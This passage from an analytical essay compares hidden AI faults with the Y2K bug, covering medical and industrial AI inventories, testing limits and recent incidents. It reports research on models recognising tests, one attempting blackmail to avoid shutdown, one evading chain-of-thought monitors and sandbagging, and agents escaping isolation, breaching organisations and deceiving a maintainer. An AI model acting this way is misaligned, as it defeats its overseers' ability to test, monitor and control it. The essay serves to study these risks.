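An operator may not know that a product contains an AI model. A supplier can fix that with one sentence in the manual, but disclosure doesn't solve the harder problem of working out how the model will behave. Even the company that trained the model can't read its behaviour from its parameters. By contrast, owners of embedded chips mostly lacked information that somebody else had, because the program existed in readable form somewhere.

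In medicine, the main inventory is the public list on the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* page. The agency identifies authorised devices for the list by AI-related terms in their summaries, and says the list is not comprehensive. A device could therefore be missing if its summary describes its model in other words.

Industry has guidance instead of a list. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. CISA notes that some of these devices now have built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. It tells plant owners to require suppliers by contract to disclose AI features, list the software in each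 product and say where any model runs. It also tells owners to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them.

The supplier may not know much either. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that a device maker may know little about how another company trained a model, what the model's limits are or when it changes. Andy Grove's thermostat maker, who bought chips without asking whether they had a date function, was in a similar position.

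### How many components, and how many at fault

The argument for mass failure in 2000 began with a count of tens of billions of chips. There is no comparable worldwide count of AI components. The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries in September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), but each entry is an authorised product that may be running in one hospital or a thousand.

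Even this small count is uncertain. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Lunde, 2026) covers devices up to 5 December 2025. A study described in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* found 1,430 by the end of that month. At the 2025 rate of 331 authorisations a year, the extra 26 days would add only about 24 devices, so most of the gap of 73 probably comes from devices the FDA had authorised earlier but not yet listed.

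The list is also mostly radiology devices (1,094 of 1,430), and MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images, in a regulated way. A fault rate measured on chatbots is therefore a poor guide to faults in these devices. Multiplying that rate by the number of devices would repeat the mistake of applying a rate for clock-mounted microprocessors to door chimes. In industry, according to CISA, small predictive models typically run in controllers and supervisory systems, while language models are more common in business offices. This division resembles Andy Kyte's classes of chip, but CISA gives no failure rates.

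The share of components at fault is harder to define for AI than it was for dates. A controller either handled the year 2000 correctly or it didn't, but every useful model gets some inputs wrong. CISA gives the example of a model that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 generators are about to fail, and the model catches 9 of them but also raises false alarms for 5% of the other 990. It classifies about 95% of the generators correctly, but only 9 of its roughly 59 alarms are real. Whether the model counts as faulty depends on what the plant expected and how much a false alarm costs.

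Few people have measured what these products do for patients. Lunde could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, and only 3 had an evaluation of outcomes such as deaths or readmissions to hospital. The lack of such evaluations doesn't show that the other 1,354 devices are faulty, but authorisation isn't strong evidence that they are sound either, because 1,376 of the 1,430 came through a route that *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) describes as streamlined for devices similar to existing ones.

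### What a wrong output does

Most machines did their work without using the year, so a wrong year seldom affected it. A model's output is often the work itself, as in a program that looks for tumours in scans. Few AI components would therefore meet the conditions that cleared most chips in 1999.

A wrong output does harm only if the people and equipment that use it fail to stop it. In August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices, which would judge risk by the harm a wrong output could do and by how independently the device acts. The agency's page for it, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, says the paper is not guidance or policy. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence: giving information, directing an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting with full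 autonomy. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) contrasts a score for the risk of future heart trouble with an instruction to seek emergency care. A chatbot can move from one level towards the next during a single conversation.

CISA recommends that industrial plants keep a person involved in control decisions and be able to fall back to ordinary automation or manual operation. It says language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions there. In plants that follow this advice, people will reject many of an AI component's wrong recommendations.

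But a person can only reject an output that looks wrong. A printout dated 1900 looks wrong to anyone, while a language model can produce a plausible false answer. CISA also warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need to run the equipment without it. The human check could therefore weaken the longer a model seems to work well.

### When many products share one model

AI products give a new reason to fear that machines will stop together. A base model, also called a foundation model, is a large general-purpose model that other companies build products on. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA recognises that many generative AI devices will rely on another company's base model. Each device maker adds its own instructions, reference documents and filters, but ten products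 from ten companies could still use the same model.

Suppose the base model confuses two drugs with similar names. Every product that asks it about those drugs may repeat the mistake, unless the product's own documents or filters catch it. A hospital that uses one product to check another gets little protection if both rely on this model, just as it would from two identical controllers. The products may fail at different times, because each one fails when somebody asks about those drugs.

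A bad update is more like the rollover, because a developer that runs the base model on its own computers can change it for every product at once. A company might test its device in March and, without changing its own code, be selling one that behaves differently in April. Arnold & Porter report that the FDA has asked how manufacturers should detect and evaluate such changes. A product with its own fixed copy of the model would avoid a bad update but also miss the correction. When the developer hosts the model, one correction can reach every product within a day, which was impossible for chips soldered to circuit boards.

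How often such products make the same mistake depends on how much the makers' additions change the answers. Researchers could measure this by giving the products the same questions and comparing their errors. Counting manufacturers can't replace this test, because products from different companies may share a base model. The devices on the FDA's list come from 740 companies, but they would be much less varied than they appear if all those companies used the same one.

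The FDA has said it will explore ways to mark devices on its list that use foundation models. Its discussion paper also suggests a voluntary file in which a model's developer gives the agency confidential information that device makers can cite. Such a file could help the FDA see which products depend on the same model, but a hospital would still have to ask its suppliers.

### A fault without a date

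The last premise of the Y2K argument was that nobody could find the faults in time. Engineers disproved it largely because they knew what to look for.

| | Date fault in 1999 | Fault in a trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A date that everyone knew in advance | Mostly unknown inputs or combinations of inputs |
| Timing | Midnight in each time zone | Whenever the trigger occurs, or after an update |
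| Program | Fixed until someone replaced it | May change with updates |
| Repeating a test | Gives the same result | May give a different result |
| Behaviour under test | The same as in use, if the engineer sets every clock | May differ if a language model recognises the test |

The right-hand column applies to some models more than others. A small classifier in a PLC may be fixed and always give the same output for the same input, and there is no evidence that such models can recognise a test. Language models' answers vary more because, as CISA explains, engineers usually build some randomness into them.

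An AI model can get worse even if it never changes. A factory may switch to a new raw material, or a hospital may buy a new scanner, and the model then receives data unlike any it was trained on. CISA calls this drift. Date faults were different because a controller that handled the year 2000 correctly in a test would also handle it correctly when the date arrived.

An unknown trigger makes testing much less informative. In 1999 an engineer could trigger a date fault on the first attempt by setting the clock forward. Suppose instead that a scan-reading program fails badly on one scan in 10,000, and nobody knows which feature of the scan is responsible. A test on 1,000 random scans has a 9.5% chance of including at least one that triggers the fault (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰). Raising the chance to 95% takes about 30,000 scans. A group of hospitals that reads 500,000 scans a year would encounter the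 fault about 50 times.

Scattered triggers at least allow inspectors to learn from early failures. If an AI fault appears in one case at a time, a hospital that checks a sample of outputs each month may find the fault before it does much harm. The FDA is asking whether it could accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it in practice. Monitoring also works badly against the sudden change that a bad update could cause.

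### What tests can show

A behavioural test gives a model a set of inputs and checks the outputs. It is the only method that works for every kind of model, and an owner can use it without access to the parameters. But a benchmark, a fixed set of such tests, measures performance at one time, and its inputs may not resemble those the model receives in use. The FDA is therefore also considering "shadow deployment", in which a device processes real cases without affecting anyone's care.

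A further difficulty is that language models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two versions of Anthropic's Claude model. When testers asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But it mentioned being in a test without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. An inspector who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model recognized tests less often. The 45.5% figure also calls for some caution, because a model that labeled everything a test would score 100%.

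Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this by adding or removing passages about being tested in models' written reasoning. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that these edits changed the rate of covert actions, in which a model conceals something it is doing. This suggests that recognising the test was a cause of the behaviour.

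If a model recognises a test, a pass may therefore reveal as little about its behaviour elsewhere as a roll-forward test could about the supposed hidden clocks. There was no good evidence that those clocks existed, but there is good evidence of test recognition, at least in language models.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is doing from its internal activity. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described a new method for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the method estimates how much the numbers at one layer increase the model's likelihood of using that word, immediately or later. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts. This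 produces a ranked list of words that gives a rough idea of what the model is processing.

Gurnee and colleagues tried the method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on programming tasks. When the team asked it for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the list contained words such as "fake" and "secretly" as the model began its reply, although nothing in the request suggested deception. The same model without that training showed almost none of these words. The cheating model also showed no signal on prompts unrelated to programming, so an inspector who had tried only those prompts would have missed the problem.

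The researchers' most important result for testing concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it a fictional scenario in which it could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, but in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with words like "fake" and "fictional", the model identified the scenario as a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (7%).

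By the rule of three, 180 clean runs give an upper 95% bound of about 1.7% on the rate of blackmail. The rate without recognition was 7%, about four times that bound. The bound was correct for the scenario as the researchers first presented it, but it would have been badly wrong for a model that believed the same situation was real. The 7% does not estimate the rate in ordinary use, because it comes from six versions of one scenario written to tempt the model, and from a model whose internal activity the researchers had altered. Even with the alteration, the model refused in most runs, usually because it judged blackmail to be wrong.

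The method cannot certify that a model is safe. It can identify only concepts that fit into a single unit of the model's vocabulary, and some of its lists make no sense to readers. Gurnee and colleagues also think that a well-practised bad habit might not appear in the lists. Berger's engineers could set their logic analyser to detect one event, but an inspector of a language model has to guess which words matter. The inspector also needs access to the model's internal activity, which a hospital using a model over the internet does not normally have.

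A simpler method is to train a statistical classifier to detect a single property from a model's internal numbers. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), such classifiers distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, scoring above 0.7 at the best layer, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This shows that the models hold some information about being tested, but a classifier can pick up information that a model never uses.

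### Reading a model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. An inspector or another model can check this text for signs of trouble. This is the closest thing to reading the code, but it helps only if the text reflects what the model is doing.

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that this had become less reliable. According to its *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had more control over its written reasoning than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed Astra to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the fuller technical report, which also covers tests where nobody encouraged the model to evade monitoring.

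OpenAI stresses that its findings came largely from tests in which it had told the model to evade the monitors. It found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text. In other respects it considered Astra better behaved than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did. That is reassuring, but the drop could partly mean that Astra gave the monitors less to detect. OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning, as they already do for image classifiers, which write none.

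### Why estimates may again be too high

People could easily repeat the overestimates of the 1990s. "Contains AI" is as loose a description as "contains a chip", and a count that includes every small classifier will be large, but most of the devices in it will be simple.

The most striking fault rates come from experiments designed to provoke bad behaviour. A forecaster who applied the 7% from the blackmail experiment to AI products in general would be using a rate from the wrong population, as the chip forecasters probably did. He might also count every wrong answer as an accident, although a doctor, an operator or a safety system would catch some of them before they caused harm. And he might expect 50 products that share a base model to all fail together, even though their filters and users differ.

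Nobody could prove him wrong by inspecting the models' internals. Under the old rule of counting every unknown device as faulty, the estimated fault rate for models that nobody can read would be 100%.

### Why they may now be too low

Estimates of hidden faults may be too low because they leave out undisclosed models. Buyers may also assume that untested products are sound, and treat a clean test of a language model as evidence about its behaviour in real use. A test of 1,000 cases will usually miss a fault with a rare trigger, so many faulty products would pass without anyone cheating.

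An AI component's failures may be hard to recognise. When a slot machine shut down on 31 December 1999, its owner could guess the reason. If a program misses a tumour that a doctor finds a year later, the hospital may never connect the delay with the program. Without a record of such cases, nobody can see that products from different companies are failing in the same way.

Testing an AI component also has no fixed deadline. Y2K managers had to finish testing by a set date, and by the next morning much of the world knew that the worst forecasts had been wrong. An estimate for an AI component faces no such test, so one that is too low could go uncorrected for years. Commercial interests have also partly reversed. Many suppliers in the 1990s gained from a high estimate because it helped them sell upgrades, while a company that sells an AI product gains from a low one. But companies that sell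 testing and monitoring gain from a high estimate, so commercial interests don't settle which error will be more common.

Both errors could occur at once, because people make different estimates for different purposes. A newspaper could exaggerate the danger from AI products in general while a hospital underestimated the faults in the one it had just bought. As with the chips, opacity would mainly stop them from correcting their initial estimates. The hospital's initial estimate may well be the supplier's own test result.

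## Whether hidden AI failures have been over- or underestimated so far

A few estimates about AI can already be compared with results. In the best-documented overestimate, experts expected chatbots to help untrained people with difficult laboratory biology much more than they did, though this was a feared use of AI rather than a fault in it. The clearest underestimates concerned AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps by running programs and using other software. In 2026, agents attacked real organisations' systems during security tests, and the testers took between three days and more than two months to recognise the problem.

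### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 153 people with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. A random 76 could use only the web, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off.

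The main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. The researchers had assumed values for it when they planned the trial. In a companion study, subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) had also forecast it.

| | Web only | Web and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in planning the trial | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
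| Result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

If the forecast of 27% had been right, about 21 people in the AI group would have finished, and the chance of seeing four or fewer would have been about one in a million. The 12% forecast for the web-only group is much easier to defend, because about nine people would have finished and chance alone would produce five or fewer about 9% of the time. So the forecasters were wrong about what novices could do with AI, though they may have been right about novices with only the web.

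The trial is much less informative about how much AI changed a novice's chances of completion. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The forecasters expected a ratio of 2.25 (27 ÷ 12), which falls within that interval. With only nine completions in total, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

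Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The overestimate arose partly because the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for one of the core tasks. How people used the models also contributed, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. The tasks were also harder than the planners had thought, except for growing cells, which novices did better than expected even without AI.

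Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while people who had it became less convinced that it was helping. This resembles the chip scare, in which many of the highest estimates came from people who had not tested the equipment.

Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, and developers have released much stronger models since. The researchers warn against using the trial to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do. The trial shows that experts overestimated one danger in mid-2025, but a trial with current models could have a different result.

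Other claims of exaggeration rest on argument, not on a trial. In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport considered the alarm over a model, kept private by Anthropic, that was very good at finding security flaws in software. He pointed out that Anthropic had said almost the same about its earlier Opus 4.6, with "over 500" serious flaws instead of "thousands", and that the score on a well-known security benchmark had risen only from 66.6% to 83.1%. That is a fair objection to calling the ability new, but the same scores mean that the share of unsolved problems fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Benchmark scores also don't measure what a model will do when it can't solve a problem by the intended route, which mattered in the tests that summer.

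### Agents that attacked real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models behind controls meant to isolate them from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got past those controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible.

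OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI found out when, after an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

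The problem went unrecognised for at least a week, and possibly longer. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged in OpenAI's research environment in May, more than two months earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the attack. Nobody treated this evidence as a sign of something worse.

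OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but only of events between 7 and 13 July (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). The account of what OpenAI overlooked in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

The company called the attack a failure of alignment as much as of security. Alignment means that a model pursues the aims its developers intended. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to pass a test. METR concluded in August that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. On either account, the agents were not trying to do damage, but they pursued their task in a way that nobody wanted, and weak controls let them do it.

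Anthropic disclosed similar cases on 30 July. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that three Anthropic models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April. The first break-in could have gone unnoticed for up to four months, although Anthropic must have discovered it some time before announcing it. The test set-up was at least part of the cause.

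The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was much quicker. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a test in which agents began taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and stopped every run within an hour. In the most serious case, an agent tried to deceive the maintainer of a public software project into accepting harmful code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

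Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* explains that AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' security filters to measure the most the models could do. The agents therefore had not escaped from anything. AISI had accepted this risk with earlier models and admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved. It also had not instructed the agents to avoid deceiving people, because it had not been clear that this was necessary.

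AISI found causes in both the set-up and the models. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the problem seem unsolvable unless the agent went beyond its task. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", presumably after the spirit that grants a wish in a way its owner didn't want.

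These organisations' expectations are harder to judge than those of the biology forecasters, because they have to be inferred from precautions instead of read from numerical forecasts. OpenAI expected its isolation to hold, and AISI expected agents to use their internet access to download tools. People had underestimated the faults in the Zune and the German bank cards in the same way, because they had not thought there was anything to estimate. People may not notice a missing precaution until something goes wrong, whereas a trial can show that a forecast was too high.

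The delays also make recent counts too low. Suppose one new case of this kind begins every week and takes nine weeks to discover. On any given day, about nine cases are undiscovered. If discovery takes three days, the average is about 0.4. A month with few reported cases is therefore better evidence that few occurred where somebody is watching closely. AISI is now checking its older tests for behaviour that it may have missed.

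### Ten runs out of 122

AISI's report is unusually useful because it gives the total number of runs. AISI staff ran the tests 122 times across seven models and found unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or 8.2%. The table below shows the results by model. The intervals assume the runs were independent.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10–36% |
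| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4–15% |

The 8% figure describes none of these models well. If AISI had run each model equally often and each model's rate had stayed the same, the overall figure would have been 3.4%. If it had tested only Mythos 5, the figure would have been 21%. The average depends on the mix of models tested, just as the average British failure rate in 1997 depended on the mix of simple and sophisticated equipment.

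The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions came from a single agent's sustained effort. Intervals that accounted for this dependence would be wider than those in the table.

It would be a larger error to apply the 8.2% rate to AI products in ordinary use, because AISI's runs all combined a hard hacking problem, open internet access and disabled filters. AISI notes that the models are not on sale in that form. If a company's customers gave its agents a million tasks a day, someone making this error would estimate that the agents take unsanctioned action in 82,000 of them.

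If instead only one task in 1,000 resembles the test, and filters prevent nine out of ten incidents, the same rate gives 1,000 × 0.082 × 0.1, or about 8 incidents a day instead of 82,000. Both assumptions are invented, but they show how much the answer depends on differences between the test and ordinary use. Applying the test rate without adjusting for those differences would repeat the mistake of the Y2K forecasters who applied failure rates from suspect devices to every chip in the world.

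If agents misbehave in one of every 100,000 ordinary tasks, the other 999,000 tasks add about 10 incidents a day, more than the dangerous tasks produce. AISI's runs can't be used to estimate this rate because none of them was an ordinary task. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300,000 ordinary runs without an incident to show that the rate was below one in 100,000. Even that result would be uncertain, because agents may recognize tests and behave differently in them.

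The rate may be lower in ordinary use because, according to OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement after the event, and detecting an attack doesn't necessarily prevent it. AISI wrote that there was "no clear indication" of similar activity outside tests. That is mildly reassuring, but testers examine their agents' records much more carefully than most customers do, and AISI says it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is outside tests.

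Most disclosures don't allow even this much analysis. Three breached organisations could mean a breach in 1% of 300 runs or in 0.001% of 300,000. The number of incidents alone isn't enough to calculate the rate, just as the failure rate of aircraft electronics couldn't be calculated from the 120 non-compliant chips that KLM reportedly found.

A rising count of reported failures doesn't show that the failure rate is rising, either. On 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's first announcement, two independent testing organisations disclosed further cases. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) described them as part of a growing string. Models may have become more likely to misbehave, but testers were also running more capable agents and had a new reason to look through their records. To separate these explanations, we would need to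 know how many runs there were and what share of them people had checked.

The count also depends on the unit, since AISI's case can be counted as 19 actions, 10 runs or one incident. Dividing the 19 actions by the 122 runs gives 16%, but this is not the share of runs that went wrong, because a single run could contain several actions.

### The argument over the comparison with Y2K

Writers who call the alarm about AI another Y2K are usually making a broader claim than one about fault rates. In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) groups Y2K, climate change and COVID as examples of the same kind of panic. He also claims there is circumstantial evidence that somebody planned the latest alarm and staged the incidents behind it, though he concedes there is no direct proof. Staging is hard to reconcile with the AISI case, in which a government institute exposed its own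 mistakes. Strom's view of the dangers is more moderate than that title suggests. In a second article published the same day, *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped* (2026), he accepts that cyberattacks, control of information and economic harm are real risks.

In *AI Is Driving Many Crazy*, Briggs argues that AI is only computer models, that people have connected such models to everything for years, and that society copes when air traffic control or payment systems go down. If a model misbehaves, he says, its owners can unplug it. He also complains that the fear of AI is too vague to test, because people who can't defend one specific danger move on to another.

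The AISI case supports Briggs on the last point, since the staff stopped every agent within an hour of noticing the problem. But they took three days to notice it, and OpenAI took much longer. Briggs also thinks that programmers can simply insert code to stop a model from blackmailing anyone, and that a model could blackmail someone only if programmers had allowed it. That would be true of a clock driver, but a trained model's behaviour doesn't come from lines of code that somebody wrote.

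Others use the comparison to criticise human credulity or commercial motives. Noll (2026), in *Do I Worry about AI?*, lists the Y2K crisis among earlier developments that were supposed to change everything, and worries more about people's readiness to scare themselves. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the Y2K bug was real but argues that fear led to a spending frenzy, and that companies are now profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, argues similarly from failed predictions of catastrophic war. His examples give good reason to distrust confident forecasts of human extinction, but they have little bearing on how often an agent misbehaves during a test.

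The main reply is that Y2K was quiet because people prepared for it. In *Y2K 2.0*, Dash (2026) writes that experts around the world protected everyone from the worst effects, so ordinary people noticed nothing and concluded that the problem was never real. He expected AI tools to expose so many security flaws that every organisation would have to update its systems at once, as in 1999. But he says that this time nobody knows which systems are affected or "what date the new millennium starts".

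Dash's account of Y2K fits the payrolls and card terminals that people repaired, but not the household devices that few people checked. He also advises readers to assume that every sizable codebase in use is exploitable. That advice, like FindLaw's about unknown devices, is sensible for deciding what to protect, but it can't be used to estimate how common hidden faults are.

Other writers also worry that AI has no deadline like Y2K's. Blessing coordinated the BBC's Y2K work in the Americas and spent months preparing for a single night. In *Every Day is Y2K*, he says he thinks AI models will keep finding new security flaws, so "there will be no midnight". Bryan (2026), in *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K*, adds that programmers knew how to fix two-digit years and that nobody wanted the bug, while millions of people are deliberately making AI more powerful. These differences make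 preparation harder, but they don't show that the danger is greater.

Writers' views on the danger of AI don't neatly match their views on whether Y2K was real. Noonan, in *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, took the danger of AI very seriously but assumed that the Y2K danger had been imaginary. In *AI and the ghosts of tech booms past*, Selfridge, who directs cyber security at the consultancy CGI, calls Y2K a real technical risk that came to look like an overreaction, and thinks AI can likewise be both real and overhyped. The comparison is still in use. In November, Smith (2026) titled a piece *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, with a summary line that called for the nation to modernise "but safely".

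Zachary Loeb, writing for the Social Science Research Council, suggests that talk of existential risk may distract people from duller dangers. He asks which harmless-looking technical standards adopted today could cause trouble in thirty years. The two-digit year was such a standard, and for decades it caused almost no incidents to count.
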